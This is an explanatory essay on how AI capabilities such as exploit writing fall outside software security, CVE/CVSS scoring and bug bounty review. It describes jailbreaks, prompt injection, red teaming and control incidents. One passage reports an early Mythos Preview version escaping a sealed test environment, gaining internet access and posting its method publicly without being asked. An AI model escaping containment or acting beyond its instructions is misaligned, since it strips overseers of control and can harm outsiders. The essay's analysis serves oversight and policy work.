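# Why AI capabilities fall through existing security and product review categories

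## What does a review process have to assume about the thing it reviews?

A review process is a procedure for deciding whether something may go ahead. Software companies review programs for security before shipping them. Export offices decide whether goods or technology need a licence to leave the country. Product safety law requires manufacturers to show that a toy or a medical device is safe to sell, and research ethics boards must approve certain studies on people before the studies start. All four procedures predate modern artificial intelligence (AI), but they now apply to AI models.

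These procedures tend to miss capabilities, meaning anything people can get an AI model to do, whether or not its developer intended, specified or advertised it. One example is writing a program that breaks into other people's computers. Security reviewers look for defects, export officers for items on a list, product regulators for dangers in a stated use, and ethics boards for people taking part in research. The ability to write a break-in program often falls into none of these categories, so a model can pass every review that applies to it before anyone has judged what it can do.

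### What reviewers take for granted

Reviews in any field follow roughly the same steps. A reviewer sorts the thing into a category, applies that category's test, and then approves it, asks for changes or stops it. Much depends on the sorting. For example, an ethics board that decides a project involves no human subjects does not usually weigh the project's other dangers, because it has no test for them.

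A bank's login page shows what the later steps of a review rely on. The bank's engineers have a specification, a written account of what the page must do, which includes giving access to an account only when the password is right. A tester who gets in with a wrong password has found a defect, because the page has departed from its specification. The page also has an intended use, letting customers reach their money, so testers know what to try. It goes online on a particular day, so they can test it before then. When the engineers change the page, they issue a new version, and the testers know to test again.

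Reviewers can't say what counts as a defect without a specification, and there is no limit to what they might test without an intended use. If there is no clear moment of release, they can't test before it. If the thing under review can change without a new version, an old approval still applies after the thing they approved has changed.

Ordinary software does not meet these conditions perfectly. Large programs do things that nobody wrote down, and a network scanner is useful to attackers as well as administrators. But ordinary software meets the conditions closely enough for review to work most of the time, and AI meets them less closely. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI project and a hypothetical conventional one through the US Department of Defense's rules for buying software. They note that conventional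 software usually changes through managed releases, while a model's performance can slip as its data or surroundings change. A model's behaviour also varies too much across inputs for exhaustive testing. The rules gave consistent guidance on general cybersecurity, but weak or no guidance on training data, tracing a model's history and when to retrain it. The study compared documents, so it cannot show what purchasing offices do. It also deals mainly with models that get worse after purchase, whereas the worry with dangerous capabilities is that they improve.

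### A model that can break into software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it would not put on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone break into, alter or shut down a system. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software got access for defensive work. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which sets out its tests and risks, that the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk had not required this restriction.

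Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

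This can happen because of how developers make such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) explains that developers train a model on an enormous number of examples rather than writing instructions for each task. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. The mathematical goal may be only to predict the next word of a text. No one lists the abilities the trained model should have, so a tester has no such list to check the model against.

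Developers can count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and laws often use it as a rough stand-in for capability. But a developer can train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The count for that last step excludes the large amount of compute used to train the stronger model.

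### Finding out what a model can do

Testers have no specification that lists what a model can do, so they have to find out by trying things. Elicitation means getting the best performance possible from a model by improving the prompts, giving it tools, training it further or letting it compute for longer. A weak result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

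*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and performance was still rising at that limit. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do under the test's conditions, but those conditions were rather easy. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute could not say whether the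 model would succeed against a well-defended system.

A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, the software that programmers build around it to let it plan, remember and operate other programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known and since repaired vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so in the same standard set-up, but one succeeded in two cases with a proprietary scaffold. A reviewer who had tested that model without the scaffold would have recorded zero successes, even though the weights were the same. The paper adds that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure it, so outside reviewers had no suitable public test for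 some weeks.

Who can make such improvements depends on how the developer gives access to the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The company can then monitor and filter requests, or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for download. Nobody can then recall them, and users can retrain the model or remove its protections on their own machines.

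The moment of release is also hard to pin down. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an early version already in internal use to escape a sealed computer environment, and it did so and gained broad internet access. It also posted details of its method, without being asked, on several public but obscure websites. A review timed for the April announcement would have come too late to prevent this.

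Customers also don't all receive the same product. In October 2026 Anthropic set up three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer of the filters that block requests. A model's behaviour can change without new weights. For a later model in the Mythos family, Anthropic largely dealt with poor answers on suicide and self-harm by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's conversation.

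### A flaw, a failed safeguard and a capability

People use "vulnerability" or "flaw" for different kinds of problems with an AI product, including problems in the software around the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two such weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, the weaknesses let an attacker control a session remotely or impersonate the user. The testers combined them with a method for hijacking the agent, and their attack worked about half the time. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Security reviewers would recognise this kind of problem, and handling it didn't require a view on what the model could do.

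A safeguard failure is different. Safeguards are measures that stop users from drawing on a model's harmful capabilities, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests and answers, and a jailbreak is a way around them. Burges Salmon also recounts how the AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and found more than a dozen "vulnerabilities", though the word means something different here. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. But other jailbreaks tend to remain. The Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested for a December 2025 report, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

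The capability remains after engineers have repaired the software and closed the jailbreaks. During training Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of its models, with no safeguards, and uses it in some of its risk tests to see what the models can do without them. Exploit writing has no obvious patch because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the improvements that make the model better at exploiting vulnerabilities also make it better at repairing them. Developers can sometimes keep a capability from forming, for instance by filtering knowledge about biological threats out of the training data. That approach looks less promising for a skill that grows out of general programming ability, which is much of what customers are paying for.

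*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, describes advanced AI systems both as targets for attackers and as sources of threats that older cybersecurity practice cannot fully address. Some of the team disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, which gives them a reason to find the older practice inadequate. But the point does not depend on their survey, because a company can protect its servers perfectly and still leave every paying customer free to ask the model for an exploit.

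### How big was the jump?

Some of the scepticism about Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview was reasonable, since a company gains when its product looks formidable. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate skills.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Part of the public dispute turned out to involve two versions that were both called Mythos Preview, an early one that was close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that partners received in April.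 The Institute's first evaluation found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but Epoch AI later recorded that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The change of version may well explain the difference.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this increase was due to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had also offered partners and other participants up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, and earlier models might have found as many with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability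 in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the improvement was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which vulnerabilities matter.

A reviewer who wanted a yes or no about Mythos Preview would therefore have had to specify the skill, the version, the tools and the budget. The same questions apply to the stronger models that followed it. Epoch AI judged its successor, Mythos 5, modestly better, and Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's internal cybersecurity tests.

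If a company submitted such a model to each of the four established kinds of review, the reviewers would start with the category in the middle column. In their basic form, none of the four requires anyone to answer the question in the right column.

| Process | What reviewers look for | The question about capability that goes unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Software security review | A vulnerability in the product | What could a user attack with this model when it works exactly as built? |
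| Export classification | An item that matches an entry on a control list | What could someone abroad get the model to do, whatever entry it falls under? |
| Product safety review | A danger in the product's intended purpose | What can the model do outside the purpose its maker has stated? |
| Research ethics review | A study that involves human subjects | What could the finished model do to people who never took part in the study? |

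## Why can a model pass a secure development lifecycle and still be dangerous?

A secure development lifecycle is a set of security steps that a software company builds into each stage of making a program, from listing requirements to making repairs after release. Some companies, such as Microsoft, have their own. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a core set of practices that companies can add to whatever lifecycle they already use. It aims to reduce the risk of software vulnerabilities.

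The framework is voluntary, but the US government has used its buying power to spread it. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a form on which the heads of companies that sell software to the government attest that their companies follow practices from the framework. The form was still in effect in July 2025, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), a record of a meeting with twelve participants from six US agencies.

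NIST adapted the framework to AI in July 2024. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) kept most of the existing tasks unchanged, added six, and attached advice about AI to many of the rest, for a total of 48. Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model that writes working exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and takes it through these tasks carefully and honestly.

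### The lifecycle, stage by stage

The team first lists every security requirement the product must meet, drawing on laws, contracts and company policy. For this model, the requirements might be that only paying customers can reach it, no customer can read another's conversations, and nobody can copy the weights off the company's servers. The reviewer asks whether the list is complete and who is responsible for each item, and the team has good answers. The company could add a requirement that the model not write exploits, but no task in the framework calls for one. Some customers would also object, because security teams use exploits to learn which weaknesses in their own systems matter.

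During design the team makes a threat model, a written account of what in the system is worth protecting, who might attack it, how, and what would stop them. Booth and colleagues suggest including theft of the weights, poisoning of the training data with malicious examples, tampering with a supplier's component, and overwhelming the model with hostile requests. Microsoft also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads. In one of Microsoft's examples, an attacker poisons an identity-checking model so that it accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, which then works as a skeleton key. In all these cases someone attacks the model. The team has a defence against each threat, and a colleague who took no part in the design confirms that the defences match the list.

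One item on NIST's list, "malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs", comes closer to the real danger. An exploit is malicious code, so a strict reviewer could stop the project on that basis. But the related advice for programmers is to encode inputs and outputs so that unauthorized code can't run, which suggests that Booth and colleagues were thinking of code that harms the system handling it. A customer who copies an exploit from a chat window and uses it against someone else never runs it on that system.

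Code review finds nothing either, because people and scanning tools look for mistakes in the program, and the ability to write exploits is in the weights and doesn't correspond to any line of code. Booth and colleagues also tell companies to scan their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted, but nobody planted this ability. They acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, and they ask companies to document whatever the secure practices do not cover. The team can fully comply by recording that the practices do not cover the weights.

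Testing is the stage most likely to reveal the ability. Booth and colleagues recommend several methods, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and red teaming, which their glossary defines as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Testers record and rank every issue. Suppose a tester asks the model for an exploit and gets one that works. If the company requires the model to refuse such requests, the tester logs a failed safeguard and an engineer adjusts the filter. If the tester used an account with permission for security work, the model has done what the company wants, and the tester has no issue to log. The tester may well be alarmed and tell a manager, but the framework sets no level of skill at which a model fails.

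Before release, the team digitally signs the model so that recipients can check that nobody has altered it. The team also archives a copy with a record of the training and chooses secure default settings. These steps confirm that customers get the model the company built. Deciding who should get it is part of deployment, which Booth and colleagues leave out of their scope. Microsoft lists "AI model publishing" as one of six areas in its lifecycle for AI, and a company could use that step to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. But Microsoft's short description mentions only processes for releasing and managing models.

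After release, the team collects reports of vulnerabilities, fixes the flaws and looks for root causes. Suppose a hospital reports that someone used the model to break into its patient records. The team checks for a stolen account or a failed filter and finds neither. The weakness was in the hospital's software, so the team has nothing of its own to fix and closes the report. NIST guidance by Booth and colleagues does recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model, and Microsoft has added shutdown mechanisms. Managers could use either to deal with a dangerous capability, although the NIST advice appears under a task about responding to vulnerabilities.

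### The model as target and as source

The reviewers in this example did their job, which was to protect the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses the engineering distinction between security, which protects a system from hostile people or conditions around it, and safety, which protects people, property and the natural environment from the system. Threat modelling is security work, so a team can do it well and still learn little about how its model might harm others.

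Khlaaf also notes that a system can meet its specification and still do harm. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car's specification might require it to get into the right lane for a turn. A separate safety requirement might forbid it to cross a lane line if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could reach the right lane every time and still endanger other drivers by breaking the safety requirement.

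A threat model for the exploit-writing model will be quite different depending on whether the model is the asset or the threat. If it is the threat, it also matters whether a person directs the model.

| | The model as an asset | The model as a customer's tool | The model acting without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | A thief or saboteur | A customer | The model, while working on a task |
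| What happens | A thief copies the weights, or a saboteur poisons the training data | The customer asks for an exploit and uses it | The model breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter |
| Who suffers | The developer, and anyone the thief then attacks | The owner of the system under attack | The developer or an outsider |
| Does it take a flaw in the developer's security? | Usually | No | Not always |
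| What helps | Encryption, access limits, checks on data | Vetting of customers, refusals, filters on requests | Sealed test environments, monitoring, a way to stop the model |

A secure lifecycle deals well with threats to the model as an asset. Preventing theft also reduces the other dangers, because a thief who has the weights can strip out the safeguards. Booth and colleagues recommend extra protection for weights in proportion to the risk, such as requiring several people to approve access or keeping the weights on machines with no network connection. But the team can't tell how much protection is proportionate without knowing what a thief could do with the model, and none of the 48 tasks is to find that out.

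US agencies have recently begun to distinguish threats to a model from threats that come from the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, meaning AI systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the federal agencies' term for AI since a 2026 executive order, and it does not mean superhuman AI. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator has set. They say a control incident starts with the AI system itself, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its data comes under threat.

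That definition covers a model acting without instructions but not one serving as a customer's tool. The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed when an adversary directs it, so a customer who asks for an exploit and gets one has not caused a control incident. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident does include breaches of acceptable use policies, so a developer whose terms forbid such requests could record one as a cybersecurity incident. But if the customer has permission to do security work, neither definition applies until the exploit reaches someone's system.

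### What the AI versions add

NIST, Microsoft, Google and the policy research organization RAND have all written versions of the lifecycle for AI, and these versions mostly add more things to protect. Booth and colleagues added six tasks, which cover monitoring software as it runs, protecting training data, protecting weights, checking data for tampering, recording where data came from, and including hostile examples in training and testing.

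Their glossary, however, defines some of the models they cover by what those models can do. It uses the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 executive order that commissioned the work: a large, broadly trained model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. A company would need capability tests to know whether its model qualifies, but it can complete every secure development task without running those tests, because the same tasks apply to all generative AI.

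Booth and colleagues write that their guidance addresses only cybersecurity risk, and they refer readers to other NIST publications for other risks, such as privacy, intellectual property and bias. They note that a company's approach may change as it responds to "new or elevated capabilities", but they give no method for noticing them. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft of the next edition of the basic framework, has the same stated aim of reducing the risk of software vulnerabilities.

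In a parallel project, NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt controls from its general security catalogue to particular uses of AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that the overlays would focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. For AI developers, though, NIST (2025) has suggested connecting the catalogue, if it has the resources, to both the 2024 development practices and a draft guide on managing the risk of dual-use models being misused. Developers would then find advice on misuse alongside their security tasks.

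In November 2026 NIST published three further documents. The first is a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and other AI systems (NIST, 2026), in which the model is again the target. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST requests comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST has begun to write about how to test what models can do, but in a separate document from the one that development teams follow.

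Microsoft's AI lifecycle covers six areas: threat modelling, visibility into what an AI system is doing, protection of its memory, the identity and permissions of agents, publishing, and shutdown. As Microsoft describes them, none includes a test of how well a model can do something dangerous. Microsoft does recognize that models and tools now change faster than traditional reviews can keep up with, which leaves less time for testing, and that the risk of misuse grows when tools develop faster than norms for using them.

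Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, which accompanies the company's Secure AI Framework, assumes that an organization has already defined the problem it wants AI to solve. Evaluation then mostly means checking for overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The primer also recommends measuring how much private data the model has memorized, and the risk it lists under evaluation is data poisoning. A test for overfitting can show that a model is worse at its task than it seemed, but it can't show that the model is also good at something outside that task.

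The headings in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* come closest to covering dangerous capabilities. All four of its stages, from design to operation, include a group of controls called "evaluation, red-teaming, and safety testing." The six main controls for the evaluation step include simulated attacks, penetration tests and checks for tampering. A tester who applied all six would learn how easily an attacker could manipulate the model, but little about how well the model could attack anything else. RAND scored its controls by how much they reduce the threats in two existing catalogues, which may partly explain this gap. Reducing a danger that is missing from both catalogues adds nothing to a control's score.

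### Is an AI model still software?

Some practitioners think the real mistake is treating AI as special. At the meeting that Hamer and colleagues recorded, participants argued that systems built on language models are still software and that the usual catalogues of software weaknesses can describe their faults. In their view, people who analyse these systems as AI are missing "the bulk of the problem". Participants also worried that data scientists build many of these systems and may have no security training.

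The weaknesses that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent were mostly familiar and quick to fix. Ordinary precautions also help when the model itself causes the trouble. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organizations to give agents only the access they need, limit their network connections to an approved list, and prepare a way to stop them quickly. Security engineers would recommend much the same for an untrusted program. But the precautions now need to be more robust, since the agencies advise organizations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

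The claim about "the bulk of the problem" is less well supported. It comes from a discussion among software security practitioners, and Hamer and colleagues report no count of failures to back it up. Even if most failures are ordinary, we can infer little from that about how bad the unusual ones could be. Some participants were uneasy about treating language models like other programs, and wanted to keep them far from weapons systems because people understand the risks so poorly. In a separate discussion of the government's attestation form, participants remarked that you can have a clean kitchen and still make dangerous food. They were talking about ordinary software, but the comparison fits a model with a dangerous capability better.

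Khlaaf has the opposite complaint, that AI developers borrow methods from security and safety engineering but drop the conditions that make them work. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a language model for harmful answers and then adjusting the model, which Khlaaf would call boundary testing or stress testing. This can mislead a reviewer, because two companies might both report red teaming when one paid people to break into its servers and the other paid people to ask its model for bomb recipes. The reviewer would not learn from either report how well the company's model writes exploits.

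Khlaaf would rather start with safety engineering, in which a team lists the harms a system could cause, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and works out how to reduce them. This analysis can include security threats, because an attack on the system is one way harm can occur. A team working this way could at least list the possibility that the model helps a customer break into a hospital.

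But Khlaaf acknowledges that safety engineering also has difficulties with AI. Engineers struggle to decide how much risk is tolerable when they can't estimate how often a model will fail. They also can't simply prove mathematically that a model behaves as it should, because its design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf proposes describing the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. This is sensible for a hospital buying a system to summarize patient notes. It is much harder for a company that sells access to a general-purpose model, because the company doesn't know most of the uses, and a customer who signed up for help with spreadsheets can also ask the model for an exploit.

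The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted in 2026 ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important priorities, and threat models of AI systems attacking the infrastructure they run on fifth among the most cost-effective. This suggests that they also find the existing methods inadequate, although some of the people who wrote the paper sell such audits. The audits would check how secure a company and its systems are, not what its models can do.

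People who say AI is software are right about how to protect a model and largely right about how to contain it, and developers who neglect ordinary security because their product is new are taking a foolish risk. Khlaaf is right that this security work does not measure what the model could do to anyone else. A company could measure that without a new lifecycle, by having its red team do it in the testing stage. But the results would change nothing unless the company had written a requirement before testing began that defined how capable a model must be to need further protection before release.

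## When does a harmful capability count as a reportable flaw?

Software makers have an established routine for handling flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maintainers, who confirm it, write a repair called a patch, and publish a notice telling users to install it. The notice usually includes a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a single name, and a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

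Suppose an intruder gets an AI model to write an exploit for a weakness in a hospital's database software, then uses it to break in. The weakness can get a CVE number and a CVSS score, but the model's ability to write the exploit can't. If the intruder had to jailbreak the model first, the jailbreak probably won't get either one, although a few companies would accept a report of it and Anthropic has proposed a separate scale for it.

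### From a report to a patch

MITRE, a US non-profit, has run the CVE list since 1999, and CISA pays for it. By April 2026 the list held 327,000 records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and 502 organizations were authorized to assign CVE numbers. Many of them are software companies that assign numbers to flaws in their own products.

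OpenAI is one of them, and its November 2025 CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) shows how the routine works. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a researcher's report within three business days. Its security team then checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. Once the team has confirmed the flaw and started on a repair, it often reserves a CVE number. Both sides keep the details private until there is a fix or an adequate workaround. Then they agree on a date and OpenAI publishes the record, crediting the researcher if asked.

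OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense, since a CVE number mostly helps users find out what they need to update, and users can't update OpenAI's servers. But it means that even an ordinary security flaw in a hosted model may never appear on the CVE list.

CVE policy, as summarized in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that the system works when people need it.

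### Working out a score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams. The latest version is 4.0, but version 3.1 has a formula that is easy to calculate by hand. An analyst rates eight properties of the flaw. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker can launch it from (AV), how complex it is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR), and whether another user has to do something (UI). Three describe how much confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) the target loses. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads to other systems.

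Take an email assistant built on a language model. An attacker uses prompt injection to make it leak its owner's private messages. The attack works over a network (AV = 0.85), has low complexity (AC = 0.77) and needs no privileges (PR = 0.85), but the owner has to ask the assistant to read the attacker's message (UI = 0.62). Confidentiality loss is high (C = 0.56), and the other two losses are zero. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list these values, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula:

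Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The score is the sum of Impact and Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If Impact is 0 or less, the score is 0.

For the email assistant, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and Exploitability is 2.84. They add up to 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5, a "medium" score.

An intruder who jailbreaks a model to get attack code doesn't read restricted data on the model's own system, alter anything there or interrupt the service. C, I and A are all zero, so Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 1), which is zero, and so is the score. The score stays zero even if the jailbreak works over the internet at the first try for anyone, which gives the maximum Exploitability of 3.89.

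FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* ties integrity to whether people can trust information, and measures its loss by what data an attacker can modify. An intruder who jailbreaks a model modifies no data on the model's system, so the jailbreak would not count as a loss of integrity under this definition, even if it damages the integrity of the safeguards.

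### Counting the victim's losses

The scope setting looks more promising, because FIRST added it for flaws in one component that do damage in another. The security company Tenable gives the example of a flaw in a web application that also affects the browser of someone using it. When an analyst sets scope to "changed", the sum of Impact and Exploitability is multiplied by 1.08 and Impact has a new formula, in which B stands for the part in square brackets above:

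Impact = 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵

Changing the scope alone leaves the jailbreak's score at zero, because B is still zero and Impact comes to about −0.22. To raise the score, the analyst also has to count the hospital's losses. Version 3.1 allows this, since analysts can score the other component's losses when scope has changed. If the hospital loses everything, the score rises to 10.

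| Case | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection leaks private messages | 3.60 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| The same, if the leak crosses into another system (scope changed) | 3.99 | 2.84 | 7.4 |
| Jailbreak yields attack code | 0 | 3.89 | 0 |
| The same, with scope changed and no losses counted | −0.22 | 3.89 | 0 |
| The same, with scope changed and the hospital's total loss counted | 6.05 | 3.89 | 10 |

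A score of zero is probably correct. FIRST tells analysts to score the outcome "most directly and predictably associated with the attack", and to stick to outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. The jailbreak produces only code. The hospital's losses also depend on the intruder using that code, the weakness in the database and the failure of the hospital's other defences. The database flaw already has its own score, which covers those losses.

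A score of 10 would not be much use anyway, because none of the eight settings records how much the model added. The score would be 10 whether the intruder got an exploit that only a handful of experts could write or one that anyone could download.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* replaces scope, which users found confusing according to Tenable, with separate ratings for losses to the vulnerable system and to "subsequent systems." An analyst could now enter no loss for the model's system and a high loss for the hospital's, and the score would be above zero. But the analyst still has to decide whether a hospital that someone attacks later, with code copied from a chat window, is a subsequent system of the model, and the new ratings don't make that decision easier to defend.

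AI companies could also add their own measures. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that version 3.1 came with a framework for extensions, after specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had complained for years that scores were misleading. But an extension leaves the official measures in place, so the jailbreak's base score would still be zero.

The CVSS formula looks strange, and FIRST has never explained why one term is raised to the fifteenth power, but it does summarize expert opinion about software vulnerabilities. According to Mell and colleagues, experts sorted real vulnerabilities into levels of severity, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would reproduce the sorting. To check the result, Mell's team asked twelve of the experts who maintain CVSS to compare 66 types of vulnerability, which account for 90% of those in the US national database.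 The scores differed from the closest ranking consistent with the experts' opinions by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most. The formula was not built from opinions about jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful. The zero means only that it is not a software vulnerability.

### What AI companies accept

A researcher can report a problem that has no CVE number, and many companies pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined which reports 264 companies that sell AI products say they will accept, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and collected every disclosure policy they could find. Where a policy mentioned AI problems, they also compared archived versions to track changes up to August 2025.

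Of the companies reviewed, 36% had no public reporting channel, 40% ran bug bounties, and the rest accepted reports without paying or just gave a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI problems. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI problems and only 8% lacked a channel.

The study's acceptance rates cover only the companies that mention a given problem, so some rest on very few cases.

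| Type of problem | Companies that accept it, out of those that mention it |
|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 of 9 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Hallucination, or confident false statements | 1 of 7 (14%; the paper's summary gives 17%) |

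This pattern closely fits the CVE definition. Companies accept reports of lost data and stolen models, and mostly turn down reports about what a model produces. Eight justified this by saying that such problems had no demonstrable security impact, and seven by saying that the model was behaving as expected. The policies don't show what happens to reports in practice, and a company that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may still fix the ones it hears about. Piao and colleagues also matched the companies to 320 publicly recorded AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the companies' policies concentrated on technical flaws.

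Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. The first reason makes sense for a company protecting its users from one another, but the hospital isn't part of any session and may not be a Google customer.

Google kept the exclusion when it set up a separate reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are all out of scope. Google wants the programme to attract security and abuse reports and reward them quickly, and considers a bounty the wrong format for content problems. It asks people to report those with the tools inside each product, so that the report includes the model and the context. Attacks that leak private data or change a victim's account remain in scope, with rewards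 of up to $20,000. The leaking email assistant would presumably qualify because of the leak, even though prompt injection itself is excluded.

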